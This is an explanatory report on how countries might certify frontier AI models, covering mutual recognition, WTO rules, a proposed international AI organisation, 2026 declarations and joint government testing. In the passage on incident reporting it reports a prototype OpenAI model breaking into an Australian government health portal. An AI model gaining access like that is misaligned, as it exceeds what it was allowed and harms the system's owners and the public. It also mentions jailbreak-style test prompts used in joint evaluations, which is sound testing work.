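# Certifying frontier AI across countries: mutual recognition, shared standards and national approval before release

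## What is certified, and what another country can accept

Certification is a written statement, by a body other than the maker, that a product, process or organisation meets specified requirements. It is routine for lifts, medical devices and secure software. Several governments now want something like it for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the systems that companies build on them. Developers release these models worldwide but governments regulate country by country, so each government has to decide whether to check a model itself or accept a check another country has already made.

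Suppose a developer wants to release a finished model in the European Union, the United States, China and Japan, and each requires its own review before release (the law does not currently require this in all four). Suppose the reviews take six, eight, ten and four weeks. If the developer can apply to all four at once, it can release the model in the last market after ten weeks. If the reviews have to follow one another, perhaps because one small team answers every regulator's questions, that takes twenty-eight weeks. Either way, the developer pays for four sets of tests, and if one authority demands a change, such as a stricter filter on chemistry questions, the other three may have to review the altered model again.

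The public gains more from repeated reviews when the reviews differ. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each review independently catches 60% of the serious faults that reach it. Of every hundred faults, the first review catches 60, the second 24, the third about 10 and the fourth about 4. If all four authorities run the same tests in the same way, the later reviews catch almost nothing new, except when the first reviewer was careless. Real reviews presumably fall somewhere between these two cases, and much of the disagreement about foreign certificates is about where they fall.

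### From a requirement to a certificate

Conformity assessment is the general term for testing, inspection, audit or certification that shows whether something meets stated requirements. These terms come from the ISO/IEC 17000 series, which two international standards bodies publish jointly. *AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body, applies the series to AI and shows who does what.

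Suppose a legislature requires that a model not give substantial help to someone building a biological weapon. No laboratory can test against that requirement until a standard specifies which questions a tester puts to the model, how many attempts the tester gets and which score counts as a failure. Committees of experts from industry, government and universities usually write such standards. After a laboratory runs the test, a certification body checks the results and the findings of its own inspectors and auditors against a written scheme, which lists the requirements and how to check them. It then grants or refuses the certificate.

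The bodies that test and certify products also have to be checked, and accreditation is formal confirmation that they are competent and impartial. The accreditor examines the laboratory or certifier, not the product. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), the report of an international working group, gives the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) and the Standards Council of Canada as examples of accreditors.

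In the ISO vocabulary, a maker can assess its own product and a customer can assess a supplier's, but only an independent third party can certify one. A developer that publishes its own safety evaluations has therefore not certified its model, however good the evaluations are. Kuch and Kirmes distinguish the tests engineers use while building a model, which are meant for that model, from tests for conformity assessment, which must work on many different models and give comparable, repeatable results in any competent laboratory. Few of the tests developers now run on frontier models were originally designed for conformity assessment.

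### What a foreign regulator can accept

A second country can accept the first country's work at several points along this chain, and at each later point it leaves more to the first country.

| What the second country accepts | What it still decides itself | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A test result | Whether the score is good enough, and whether to allow release | That the laboratory measured correctly |
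| A certificate | Whether the certified standard satisfies its own law, and whether to allow release | The laboratory and the certifier's judgement |
| An approval decision | Little about this product, beyond any right to withdraw it later | The foreign authority's view of how much risk is tolerable |
| A whole national regime | Which countries qualify | The other country's laws and its enforcement of them, for products not yet made |

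A Japanese regulator could accept an American measurement of how well a model finds flaws in software and still set a lower limit on that ability than the Americans do. Accepting an American approval would also mean accepting a political judgement about which dangers are worth which benefits. Countries can also accept each other's whole regimes. Since 1998, New Zealand and Australia have each let shops sell most goods that are lawful in the other country. A proposal to certify countries instead of models would apply the same idea to AI.

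Governments have several ways to arrange such acceptance. One is harmonisation, in which jurisdictions adopt the same requirements or test methods. For example, a teddy bear sold in Lisbon has to meet the same EU toy-safety rules as one sold in Helsinki. But identical rules do not by themselves prevent repeat testing, because two countries can adopt the same standard and each still require tests by its own laboratory.

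Mutual recognition is an agreement by which jurisdictions accept each other's test results, certificates or approvals, whether or not their rules are identical. For example, a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States allows designated American bodies to assess Wi-Fi routers against European radio rules, and designated European bodies to assess them against American rules. Each side keeps its own rules and accepts that the other's designated bodies are competent to apply them.

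Unilateral reliance means that one regulator uses another's decision or test results without a promise that the other will do the same. Shops in Great Britain may still sell an electric kettle on the basis of the CE mark, the maker's declaration that a product meets EU law, but the EU does not accept the British equivalent. A country can begin such reliance without years of negotiation and end it when it likes, but it gets no say in the rules it relies on.

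### Before release or after it

These arrangements save waiting time only where a product needs approval before release. Under pre-market approval, nobody may release a product until a public authority has agreed, and most countries apply this rule to new medicines. Kettles don't need such approval. The maker checks the design, declares that it conforms and starts selling. The maker still has duties, but the state enforces them after release, for example when an inspector orders a dangerous kettle off the shelves.

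Pre-market approval and enforcement after release have different effects when the authority does nothing because it is short of staff or cannot make up its mind. If the product needs approval first, it stays unreleased, and the delay hurts the developer and anyone the product would have helped. If the state enforces duties only after release, the product stays on sale and any harm it does to people continues. Frontier models complicate the second case. A company can withdraw a model within minutes if it runs on the company's own servers, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

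Some rules fall between the two. Kuch and Kirmes explain that, for certain high-risk AI systems, EU law requires a favourable assessment by a notified body before the system can carry the CE mark. A notified body is an organisation, often private, that a member state designates to make these assessments. The maker therefore has to wait for an outside assessment before selling the system, but that assessment does not come from a public authority.

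### What governments have already promised

The World Trade Organization (WTO) *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* already places duties on WTO members. The central one, in Article 6.1, is to accept the results of one another's conformity assessment "whenever possible", even where the procedures differ, provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. Members must also take accreditation into account as an indication that a foreign body is competent. The agreement encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition when another member asks.

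A government that prefers its own review may hold one, but may not make it stricter than it needs for adequate confidence, given the risks. It must finish as quickly as possible, and either publish the normal processing time or tell the applicant how long to expect. If the maker later changes the product, the government may re-examine only what it needs to check that the product still conforms. Governments must also base their rules on international standards where suitable ones exist, and give "positive consideration" to treating a different foreign rule as equivalent to their own.

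These duties leave a government a good deal of room to refuse a foreign assessment. The importing country itself judges whether the foreign procedure is equivalent. National security is a legitimate objective for a technical rule and also an accepted reason for departing from international guidance on conformity assessment. An authority that wants to test whether a model is skilled at cyber-attacks or can help with weapons can plausibly cite national security.

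It is also uncertain whether the agreement covers frontier models at all. It applies to products, and a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. In *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, da Fonseca Azevedo (2024) reports that governments notify AI rules to the WTO committee that oversees the agreement, but she counts whether AI fits the framework as an unresolved question. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade*, a discussion paper by Benifei (2026), a member of the European Parliament, describes AI as affecting goods, services and data flows together, which makes a neat classification unlikely. The committee has at least taken up AI standards, which the WTO's *Committee reviews work on transparency, discusses AI, semiconductors, metrology in trade* (2025) lists among the topics for a session that November.

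Much of the practical trust between countries comes from agreements among accreditors, outside the treaty. For years, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one such arrangement for testing, calibration and inspection, and the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) ran another for certification and for the verification of claims. Accreditors from different countries evaluated one another against a common standard, ISO/IEC 17011, and those that passed treated one another's accreditations as equivalent. This meant that people in Madrid could know what a certificate from an accredited body in Seoul meant.

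The two organisations have merged. Their successor, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), announced that it began full operation on 1 January 2026 with a single recognition arrangement that covers everything the two old arrangements did. It keeps the peer evaluations, and accreditations issued under the old arrangements stay valid. According to UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI*, the organisation took the short name Global ACI in April and reaches 142 countries. ENAC, the Spanish accreditor, says the first members include 156 accreditation bodies.

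UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* gives the system's principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". The principle holds among accreditors but does not bind regulators, so the launch announcement urges governments to write the new arrangement into their laws and schemes. In March 2024 the WTO committee also adopted guidelines which, according to ILAC's *New TBT Committee Guidelines on Conformity Assessment*, recognise that the accreditors' arrangements can help results gain acceptance abroad. The guidelines are only advice, so governments can still repeat tests.

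### What the certificate is about

A certificate has to identify the thing it covers. A kettle is easy to identify by its type number, drawing and parts list, and all kettles of one type behave alike. For AI, Kuch and Kirmes list several possible objects: the organisation, a dataset, the model, the surrounding software, the hardware, or the complete system. They consider the existing ISO procedures adequate for all of them, but find that schemes written for AI are missing, as are agreed measures, such as a threshold above which a model counts as robust and a standard way to determine it. The lack of agreed measures is a large gap for frontier models, because measurement is most of the difficulty in certifying them.

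Large neural networks are also what Kuch and Kirmes call black boxes, systems whose behaviour nobody can predict well from the design. They conclude that certifiers have to assess such systems indirectly, by auditing how the company manages its AI and by monitoring the system in use. The standard for the company audit is ISO/IEC 42001, and they call certificates of this kind "the only trust anchor available" for black-box systems. Accreditors have a professional interest in that conclusion, and a well-managed company can still build a dangerous model.

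According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's working group, early AI governance standards regulate how a company makes decisions but don't specify whether those decisions should aim for safety, trustworthiness, efficiency or profit. The group wants governments to set these goals because it thinks standards committees lack the legitimacy to do so. Until governments do, two countries could share every test method and still have good reason to refuse each other's certificates.

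Even if countries agree on aims and measures, developers keep changing the model by retraining it, rewriting its standing instructions and adjusting its filters, sometimes within weeks of release. The trade rule that limits re-examination to what is necessary works for machines, because an engineer can usually say which functions a new part affects. After further training of a neural network, nobody can list which behaviours have changed before testing it, so the whole test may need to be repeated. Voiding the certificate at every update will lead developers to hold back updates, including safety fixes, but a certificate that remains valid through every update will before long describe a model that is no longer in use.

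A frontier model also has no single purpose to test against. The same model drafts letters, writes software and answers medical questions, often inside applications that other firms have built. The working group noted that there is no agreed account of who is responsible for what across the model and the applications built on it, so an auditor may not know which company to ask about a given claim. A hospital learns rather little about its own use of a model from a certificate for the underlying model, and certifying each use separately would bring back the repeated reviews that recognition was supposed to remove.

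Test results also depend on the tools and safeguards around the model. The same weights can do more with a web browser, a place to run code and several hours to work than in a plain chat window. A filter that blocks dangerous requests limits what users can get from the model but leaves the underlying ability in place. A laboratory that tests the public product measures the model and the filter together, while one that tests the bare model measures something that ordinary customers of a hosted service cannot access. Both results are useful, but a regulator abroad needs to know which one it has received.

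The difficulty grows when the developer ships different versions to different countries, such as one with stricter filters in China or one without a certain tool in Europe. A certificate from one country may then cover a product that isn't sold in the other. Certifying the weights avoids this problem, since a cryptographic fingerprint identifies a file exactly, but it doesn't show how the model behaves in use. Certifying the full configuration comes closest to covering what people use, but the certificate would need renewal most often. Certifying the developer lasts longest but gives the least information about any one model. Regulators who want to accept each other's certificates will have to agree on which of these to certify, or on some combination, before they can compare results.

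## Certifying countries instead of models

An international body could certify countries and leave weights, configurations and developers to national regulators. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out a detailed scheme in which an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify that a country has adopted minimum rules for AI and can enforce them. Certified countries would trade in AI with one another and restrict trade with the rest. The scheme leaves out AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, because the authors expected agreement on that to take much longer. Most of the twelve authors came from universities and research institutes, and two worked at Microsoft.

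### How the scheme would work

Governments start by agreeing on minimum standards. One proposed version has three kinds of licence. A developer would need the first for any model that uses more than a set amount of computation, for example 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Before training began, the developer would tell the regulator about its data, methods and hardware, and either it or an outside evaluator would assess the risks. The second licence would be for the company itself and would depend on its security and past record. The third would cover data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 specialised chips. Their operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed AI companies and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

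A domestic regulator applies these standards to the firms in its country. The IAIO then audits the country, checking that its laws include the standards and that the regulator can reliably enforce them. A small country without expert staff could ask the IAIO to inspect its firms, but the country's own authorities would still impose any penalties.

Member countries enforce certification through their trade rules. Each member bans imports of goods whose supply chain contains AI from an uncertified country. The ban could block imports of even a car if engineers designed its brakes with a model from an uncertified country. Members may also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified countries.

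A developer that faces four national reviews would gain less from certifying countries than it might hope. The certificate is a condition for trade, but an importing country could still review a foreign model before allowing its release, and according to the paper, some countries are likely to add stricter rules. The paper cites an aviation law that goes further, under which China recognises a foreign pilot's licence if the requirements behind it at least match the international minimum. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that a licence from any certified country counts in all the others, but the paper's list of the scheme's elements does not include one.

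### Three bodies that already audit countries

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee their airlines, airports and air navigation, and publishes the results. (Whether one country accepts another's approval of an aircraft design is a separate matter.) ICAO cannot ground anyone, so national authorities enforce its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) checks for itself whether a country meets them, and can keep that country's airlines out or limit their service. After the FAA downgraded Mexico in 2021, Mexican airlines could keep their existing US services but could not add new ones until it restored the rating in 2023. ICAO also helps countries that fall short. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States provided training there.

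The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits how governments apply its shipping rules. It cannot enforce them either, but other countries' ports can turn away or detain ships from a country that does not comply. Ships from compliant countries also risk inspections and delays if they use that country's ports, so its trading partners have their own reasons to want it to comply.

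The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments formed to fight money laundering, examines a country's laws and how well the authorities carry them out. It assesses countries against eleven outcomes and puts those with weak controls on a public "grey" or "black" list. Trager and colleagues want the IAIO to assess outcomes similarly. That seems wise, since a country can adopt a recommended law without hiring anyone to apply it.

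The evidence that these audits work is mixed. Trager and colleagues point out that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But ICAO only began its universal audits of countries in 1999, and better engines, navigation and training also made flying safer. The FATF figures are more relevant. The share of countries that complied with its forty recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, so governments do change their laws under this kind of pressure. But Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure whether criminals launder less money as a result. They also cite research which found that treaties with a trade component are more likely to achieve their aims, but this could be because governments attach trade penalties mainly where they already agree.

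### Why the audit stops at the regulator

One reason to audit countries instead of firms is to protect developers' secrets. To judge whether a model is safe, an inspector may need to know how the developer trained it, including the algorithms and data preparation. International staff could pass that knowledge to rival countries, and hackers could steal it from the organisation's files. Under the proposal, an American developer would show its secrets only to an American regulator, and the IAIO would see how the regulator works.

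Certifying countries also allows faster enforcement, because a national regulator can order a company to stop as soon as it finds a problem. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, where the politics are difficult and slow.

The secrecy weakens the audit. An auditor who isn't allowed to see the models has to judge a regulator by its staff, budget, paperwork and results, and a bad regulator can have good results for years if the accident it should prevent is rare. Trager and colleagues explain why small countries might invite the IAIO to inspect their firms by quoting Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who said a lift inspection would be less credible if the sign said the owner of the house had carried it out. His point applies at least as well to large countries, whose regulators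 would be inspecting their own national champions. Trager and colleagues also allow for governments that want to audit other countries themselves, as the FAA does, but this would bring back repeated reviews, this time of countries.

### Making enforcement the default

International agreements often go unenforced because punishing a violator also harms the country that does the punishing. If a member let its leading developer skip the agreed tests, the other members would all want someone to stop buying from that country, but each would lose useful AI services by doing so, and each would wait for the others to act.

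Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. Every member would then already have the import ban in its law, and the ban would take effect without a fresh decision when a violator lost its certificate. A government that wanted to keep trading with the violator would have to repeal its own law and risk its own certificate, or persuade the other members to change the standard. This would leave the governments that oppose enforcement, rather than those that support it, needing to organise. Trager and colleagues report that this approach has worked in parts of maritime regulation.

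They also admit that cutting off trade with uncertified countries makes the agreement harder to launch and easier to break up. Suppose one member supplies 60% of the AI that members buy from one another. If it leaves and loses its certificate, the remaining members' own laws cut them off from it, and many of them may find it cheaper to leave too. The hard decision also falls to the auditors. If a failed audit automatically stops trade with a major supplier, every member that depends on that supplier has a reason to press the auditors to pass it.

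### Agreement, detection and trade law

Trager and colleagues propose the scheme for a world in which states broadly agree on minimum standards and the leading AI countries already regulate at home, probably through licences. They acknowledge that powerful states' interests diverge more in AI than in aviation or nuclear energy, where all of them wanted safe flights and few new nuclear powers. Secrecy also makes it harder to agree on standards. If a developer discovers how to train the same model with a tenth of the computation, the threshold for a licence should fall to a tenth too, but explaining why would reveal the discovery. A state could recommend the new threshold without explaining it, but Trager and colleagues expect that to persuade fewer members. Some standards, such as a test of whether a model will give instructions for a terrorist attack, require less secret knowledge.

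Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a short summary of the report, that a few major players could begin before the others agree and use their trade policies to draw them in. A small group will agree on standards more easily, but its threat to withhold trade will put little pressure on other countries unless its members are large markets.

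The import ban also requires officials to find out which goods contain AI from an uncertified country. An aircraft has a registration number and a ship has a flag, but a bridge design doesn't show which model helped to calculate it. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. They point to the timber trade, where certifiers trace wood through every company that handles it, and to techniques for marking digital files. Timber companies cooperate because certified wood can sell for more, but a company that wants to hide its use of a banned model can leave the mark out.

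The ban would therefore work best against companies that openly sell access to a model, because the authorities know whom to fine, and badly against models with published weights, which a manufacturer can download and run privately on far less hardware than it took to train them. For most ordinary goods, customs officers would have to rely almost entirely on what the importer told them. The optional export controls look more practical, because advanced chips are physical objects with a highly concentrated supply chain.

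The report's appendix argues that the restrictions can be lawful under trade law, assuming WTO rules apply to AI at all. The main treaties on goods and services allow measures necessary to protect life or health, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or disguise protectionism. They also contain exceptions for essential security interests. To decide whether a measure is necessary, WTO panels weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The appendix expresses confidence about the importance of the aim. It says the contribution and the alternatives depend on the design, but that well-designed controls would probably pass, especially if they follow an international standard set by the IAIO.

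Less restrictive alternatives are a bigger problem for this scheme than the appendix suggests. A ban on a whole country also shuts out its careful developers, and one of them could often offer to have its model tested directly instead. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled on a similar case in 1998, after the United States had banned shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. It ruled against the way the US applied the ban, partly because the ban also kept out shrimp from boats that used turtle-safe nets. The US then made the rule more flexible and negotiated seriously with the exporters, and the Appellate Body accepted the ban in 2001. An AI ban could likewise make an exception for individually tested models, but then developers could get around their government's failure to regulate, and the government would feel less pressure to change.

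A country might avoid the question of alternatives by invoking the security exceptions. However, the cited clause of the goods treaty covers action in wartime or another emergency in international relations, and a routine licensing rule fits that description poorly. Export controls on chips with military uses fit the security exceptions better.

### If the United States or China stays out

Private investors put about $47 billion into AI in the United States in 2022 and $13 billion in China, according to a chart in the IAIO report. That is about 70% of the total for the fifteen countries in the chart. The import ban relies on outsiders needing the members' markets more than the members need the outsiders' products, and these two countries are the hardest to do without.

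If the United States stayed out, members would have to ban the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, along with any goods those models helped to design. It's hard to imagine a parliament in Canada or Germany voting for that. Members could exempt American products, but then the certificate would mean little. They would still have some influence over hardware, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, but using that influence against the United States would invite retaliation.

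If China stayed out and the United States joined, most members could afford the import ban, and the chip controls would have the support of the country that designs the most AI chips. The scheme would then look much like an extension of American export policy. It could still raise standards among its members, but it would do little about competition between American and Chinese developers, and reducing such competition is one of its main purposes. Trager and colleagues consider such clubs of aligned countries faster to set up and better at sharing secrets, but with less legitimacy and compliance outside the club.

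### What governments have signed

No government has set up an IAIO, but two declarations in autumn 2026 took up parts of the idea. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the first at the United Nations on 21 September. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives its text. The second, the Paris declaration of 9 November, came out of a meeting that French president Emmanuel Macron convened.

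| | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Countries whose leaders or ministers signed | 20 at launch: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates | 9: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone, the United Kingdom |
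| Other signatories | The president of the European Commission | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Synthesia |
| Notable absentees | The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India | The United States, China, India, Germany, the European Commission; Google, Meta |

The September call asks companies for transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation. It asks governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

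That institution would share some of the IAIO's tasks, but the call mentions no trade penalties and doesn't specify whether the institution would inspect companies or audit governments. Støre compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Trager and colleagues thought the IAEA model too slow and too political for AI. The call is not binding, and it sets no thresholds and creates neither an agency nor a mandatory testing regime (Hindustan Times, 2026). It also leaves open who would compel a company to test, which results should stop a release, and whether one country should accept another's tests.

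Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected to the whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he says a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carry on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions. Negotiations can go faster than that. In 1944, fifty-two governments agreed on the convention behind ICAO after about a month of talks. Trager and colleagues give this example, but add that talks often take much longer when interests diverge, as they do here.

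In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body to set containment standards for AI that can carry out cyberattacks and to keep a registry of incidents. *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026) also reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considered the EU's AI Act sufficient to address the risks from rogue AI. In the United States, six large companies had signed a White House accord the month before, with voluntary safety measures and no formal enforcement mechanism. Neither position suggests that the EU or the United States would welcome outside audits of its regulation.

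The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published in full by Government.nl, is more detailed about testing. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agree to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. They also give the existing network of government testing institutes a role in making results comparable across countries. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to build in ways to shut their models down.

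The declaration's signatories commit to compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". A government could therefore recognise a foreign standard instead of writing its own, but the text does not require it to recognise one. The promise to support independent evaluation applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so a developer could refuse. The declaration includes no international institution with the powers that the September call describes. It proposes only to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" for reporting incidents would help.

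The French presidency's announcement did not set out a timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The same report says Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the text lacks effective means of enforcement. BetaKit questions how effective the commitments can be without the United States and China. The declaration did gain the support of Britain, France and Japan, which had all stayed out in September, and it is the only one of the two declarations that developers signed.

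On 4 December, the Ditchley Foundation published another text, a set of principles for responsible AI, at a gathering in Britain. The major AI companies attended, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and Tech Leaders Unveil Principles* (2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public benefit. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. The G20 includes the United States and China, neither of which signed the September call or the Paris declaration.

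## Accepting another country's AI test results

Governments can cut repeated testing without giving an international body any authority over them. Each keeps its own law and still decides which models to allow, but takes some of its evidence from other countries. The available arrangements differ in what foreign evidence a regulator would accept and why the regulator should trust it.

| Arrangement | What a regulator accepts | Which regulators | What they rely on |
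|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition agreement for AI | Test reports or certificates from named bodies | Those of the governments that sign | The other government's choice of bodies |
| Accredited certification | A certificate against a shared standard | Any that choose to | An accreditor's check of the certifier |
| Standard evaluation report | Test results, with the methods behind them | Any, for their own decision | Their own reading of the methods |
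| AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluators | The evaluator's fitness to do the work | Any that adopt the standard | Evidence of independence, access and openness |
| UN arrangement for products with AI inside | Evidence that a product meets common rules | Those of governments that opt in | Agreed procedures for testing and inspection |

### Laboratories and certificates

A mutual recognition agreement for AI would probably follow the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States. If Japan and Canada signed one, Canadian officials wouldn't inspect Japan's testing laboratories, so they would rely on Japan to choose competent ones.

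Regulators can find it hard to accept another country's test results even for simple products. The 1998 mutual recognition agreement between the US and the EU included electrical safety, but that part broke down because the US workplace-safety agency insisted on judging European laboratories itself. An agreement on frontier AI has the further problem that both sides need rules precise enough for a laboratory to test against.

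*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report funded by Google's philanthropic arm, describes companies that don't know which of the many AI standards to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. Its plan for standards bodies makes certification and assurance "the unifying layer" between different national rules. A developer could then show one certificate from an accredited certifier to several regulators, and each could treat it as evidence under its own law. This wouldn't require a treaty, but regulators would be free to reject the certificate.

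Certification comes third in the plan, after work to make existing rules consistent with one another and to write standards faster. This order makes sense because a certifier needs a standard to certify against, but it is slow. Faveri and colleagues schedule cross-border integration for months 36 to 60 of their parallel plan for governments, and developers will have replaced today's models several times by then. Writing more standards won't speed this up by itself. A dataset the report cites already lists over 1,400 standards related to AI, but frontier models still lack agreed measures and pass marks.

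### Reports that another regulator can use

*The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) proposes that the EU's AI Office require a standard evaluation summary in the safety reports that developers of the most capable models must file under the EU's code of practice. The summary would identify the exact version of the model and the hazards that the evaluators covered. It would also describe their access to the model, their statistical tests and the methods they used to elicit its capabilities. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could use the summary to decide whether the evaluation met the regulator's own threshold, without ordering another evaluation.

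Evaluators' access to a model limits what their results can prove. With black-box access, they can only send prompts and read the answers. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's weights and internal workings. Grey-box access lies in between. If a model refuses every dangerous request in a black-box test, a regulator still doesn't know what it could do after someone disabled its safeguards.

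Christoph wants a common reporting format but not common tests, because different methods can find different risks. Allowing different tests would preserve some of the benefit of repeated reviews. But a shared format can't make two results comparable, even if it helps a regulator see that they aren't. The developer also writes the report, so a foreign regulator has to decide whether to trust a company with an interest in a good result.

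AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for third-party evaluators' independence, depth of access and transparency. Christoph wants the European Commission to endorse conditions that build on AEF-1, and to design a light accreditation process that a new evaluator could complete within six months. Accreditation would give regulators in other countries some reason to trust an evaluator they had never dealt with. But two evaluators could meet all the conditions and still get different scores for the same model.

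Christoph says qualified evaluators are scarce. He also expects his proposal to appeal mainly to countries that import AI. Governments that want to build their own may prefer domestic evaluation, even if it costs more, because it trains local experts. So the countries whose acceptance would save developers the most work might be the least interested.

Incident reports should be easier to share than certificates, since a regulator can act on a warning before anyone has verified every detail. Christoph wants evaluators to use them to improve later tests, much as aviation authorities learn from accidents. But even delivering a report can still go wrong. In June 2026, a prototype OpenAI model broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI told the government in September by emailing a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to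 adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

The problem extends beyond Australia. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The report also calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Researchers in Beijing and Cambridge led the programme behind it, and many Chinese companies contributed. Their interest matters because China is outside the network through which other governments compare testing methods.

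### Products with AI inside

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) has worked on a narrower problem, products with AI built into them. *Compliance of products with embedded artificial intelligence* (United Nations, 2024) sets out a voluntary common regulatory arrangement for governments that includes risk assessment, conformity assessment, surveillance of products on sale and human oversight of the riskier ones. It covers products such as consumer electronics, medical devices and industrial machinery, according to eTrade for all's *UNECE launches declaration on products with embedded AI calling for global cooperation*. A chatbot on a company's servers doesn't fit the arrangement well, though a robot running the same model would.

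For vehicles, UNECE administers a much stronger arrangement, a 1958 agreement under which participating countries that apply the same UN vehicle regulation accept one another's approvals. According to the European Commission (2025), this lets European manufacturers follow one set of rules and know that the other countries will treat their products as compliant with national law.

In June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum extended its rules to automated driving. S&P Global's *UN forum adopts global safety framework for automated driving systems* reports that manufacturers must manage safety over the system's whole life and use credible tests, such as simulation and track testing. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle regulation, lists two versions of the rules, UN Regulation 185 under the 1958 agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under a separate 1998 agreement. The United States and China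 have joined the 1998 agreement, which harmonises technical rules but does not oblige anyone to accept a foreign approval. A manufacturer might therefore design a car to nearly identical requirements everywhere and still have to prove again in those two markets that it meets them.

UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) recommends renewed certification before an AI update significantly changes a certified function. This rule suits a car's AI, which has a fairly limited job, better than a general-purpose model, which could need a new round of tests after almost any update.

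### What the government institutes have compared

All these arrangements depend on competent evaluators getting similar results when they test the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) has started to examine whether this happens. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

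American, British and Singaporean experts led the first joint exercise in 2024. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, skill in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a given text. The next exercise gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards. Human reviewers and an AI judge both graded the answers.

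The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability also varied when participants compared it with the human reviewers. Two laboratories could therefore collect identical answers but report different results because they graded them differently.

A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The participants focused more on problems with the test methods than on the scores. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources likewise describes the joint exercises as a way to measure AI systems more accurately. A regulator deciding whether to rely on foreign results would also want to know how much scores are likely to differ between competent laboratories.

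Britain and the United States have also tested the same models before release, sharing findings but each running its own tests. In late 2024 their institutes examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1. On the American institute's set of public hacking exercises, Claude solved about a third, slightly fewer than the best comparison model. On the British institute's apprentice-level exercises, it did somewhat better than the best comparison model. Both results can be right because the exercises differed. But if a third country had read only one report, its conclusion about whether Claude was ahead would have depended on which one it read.

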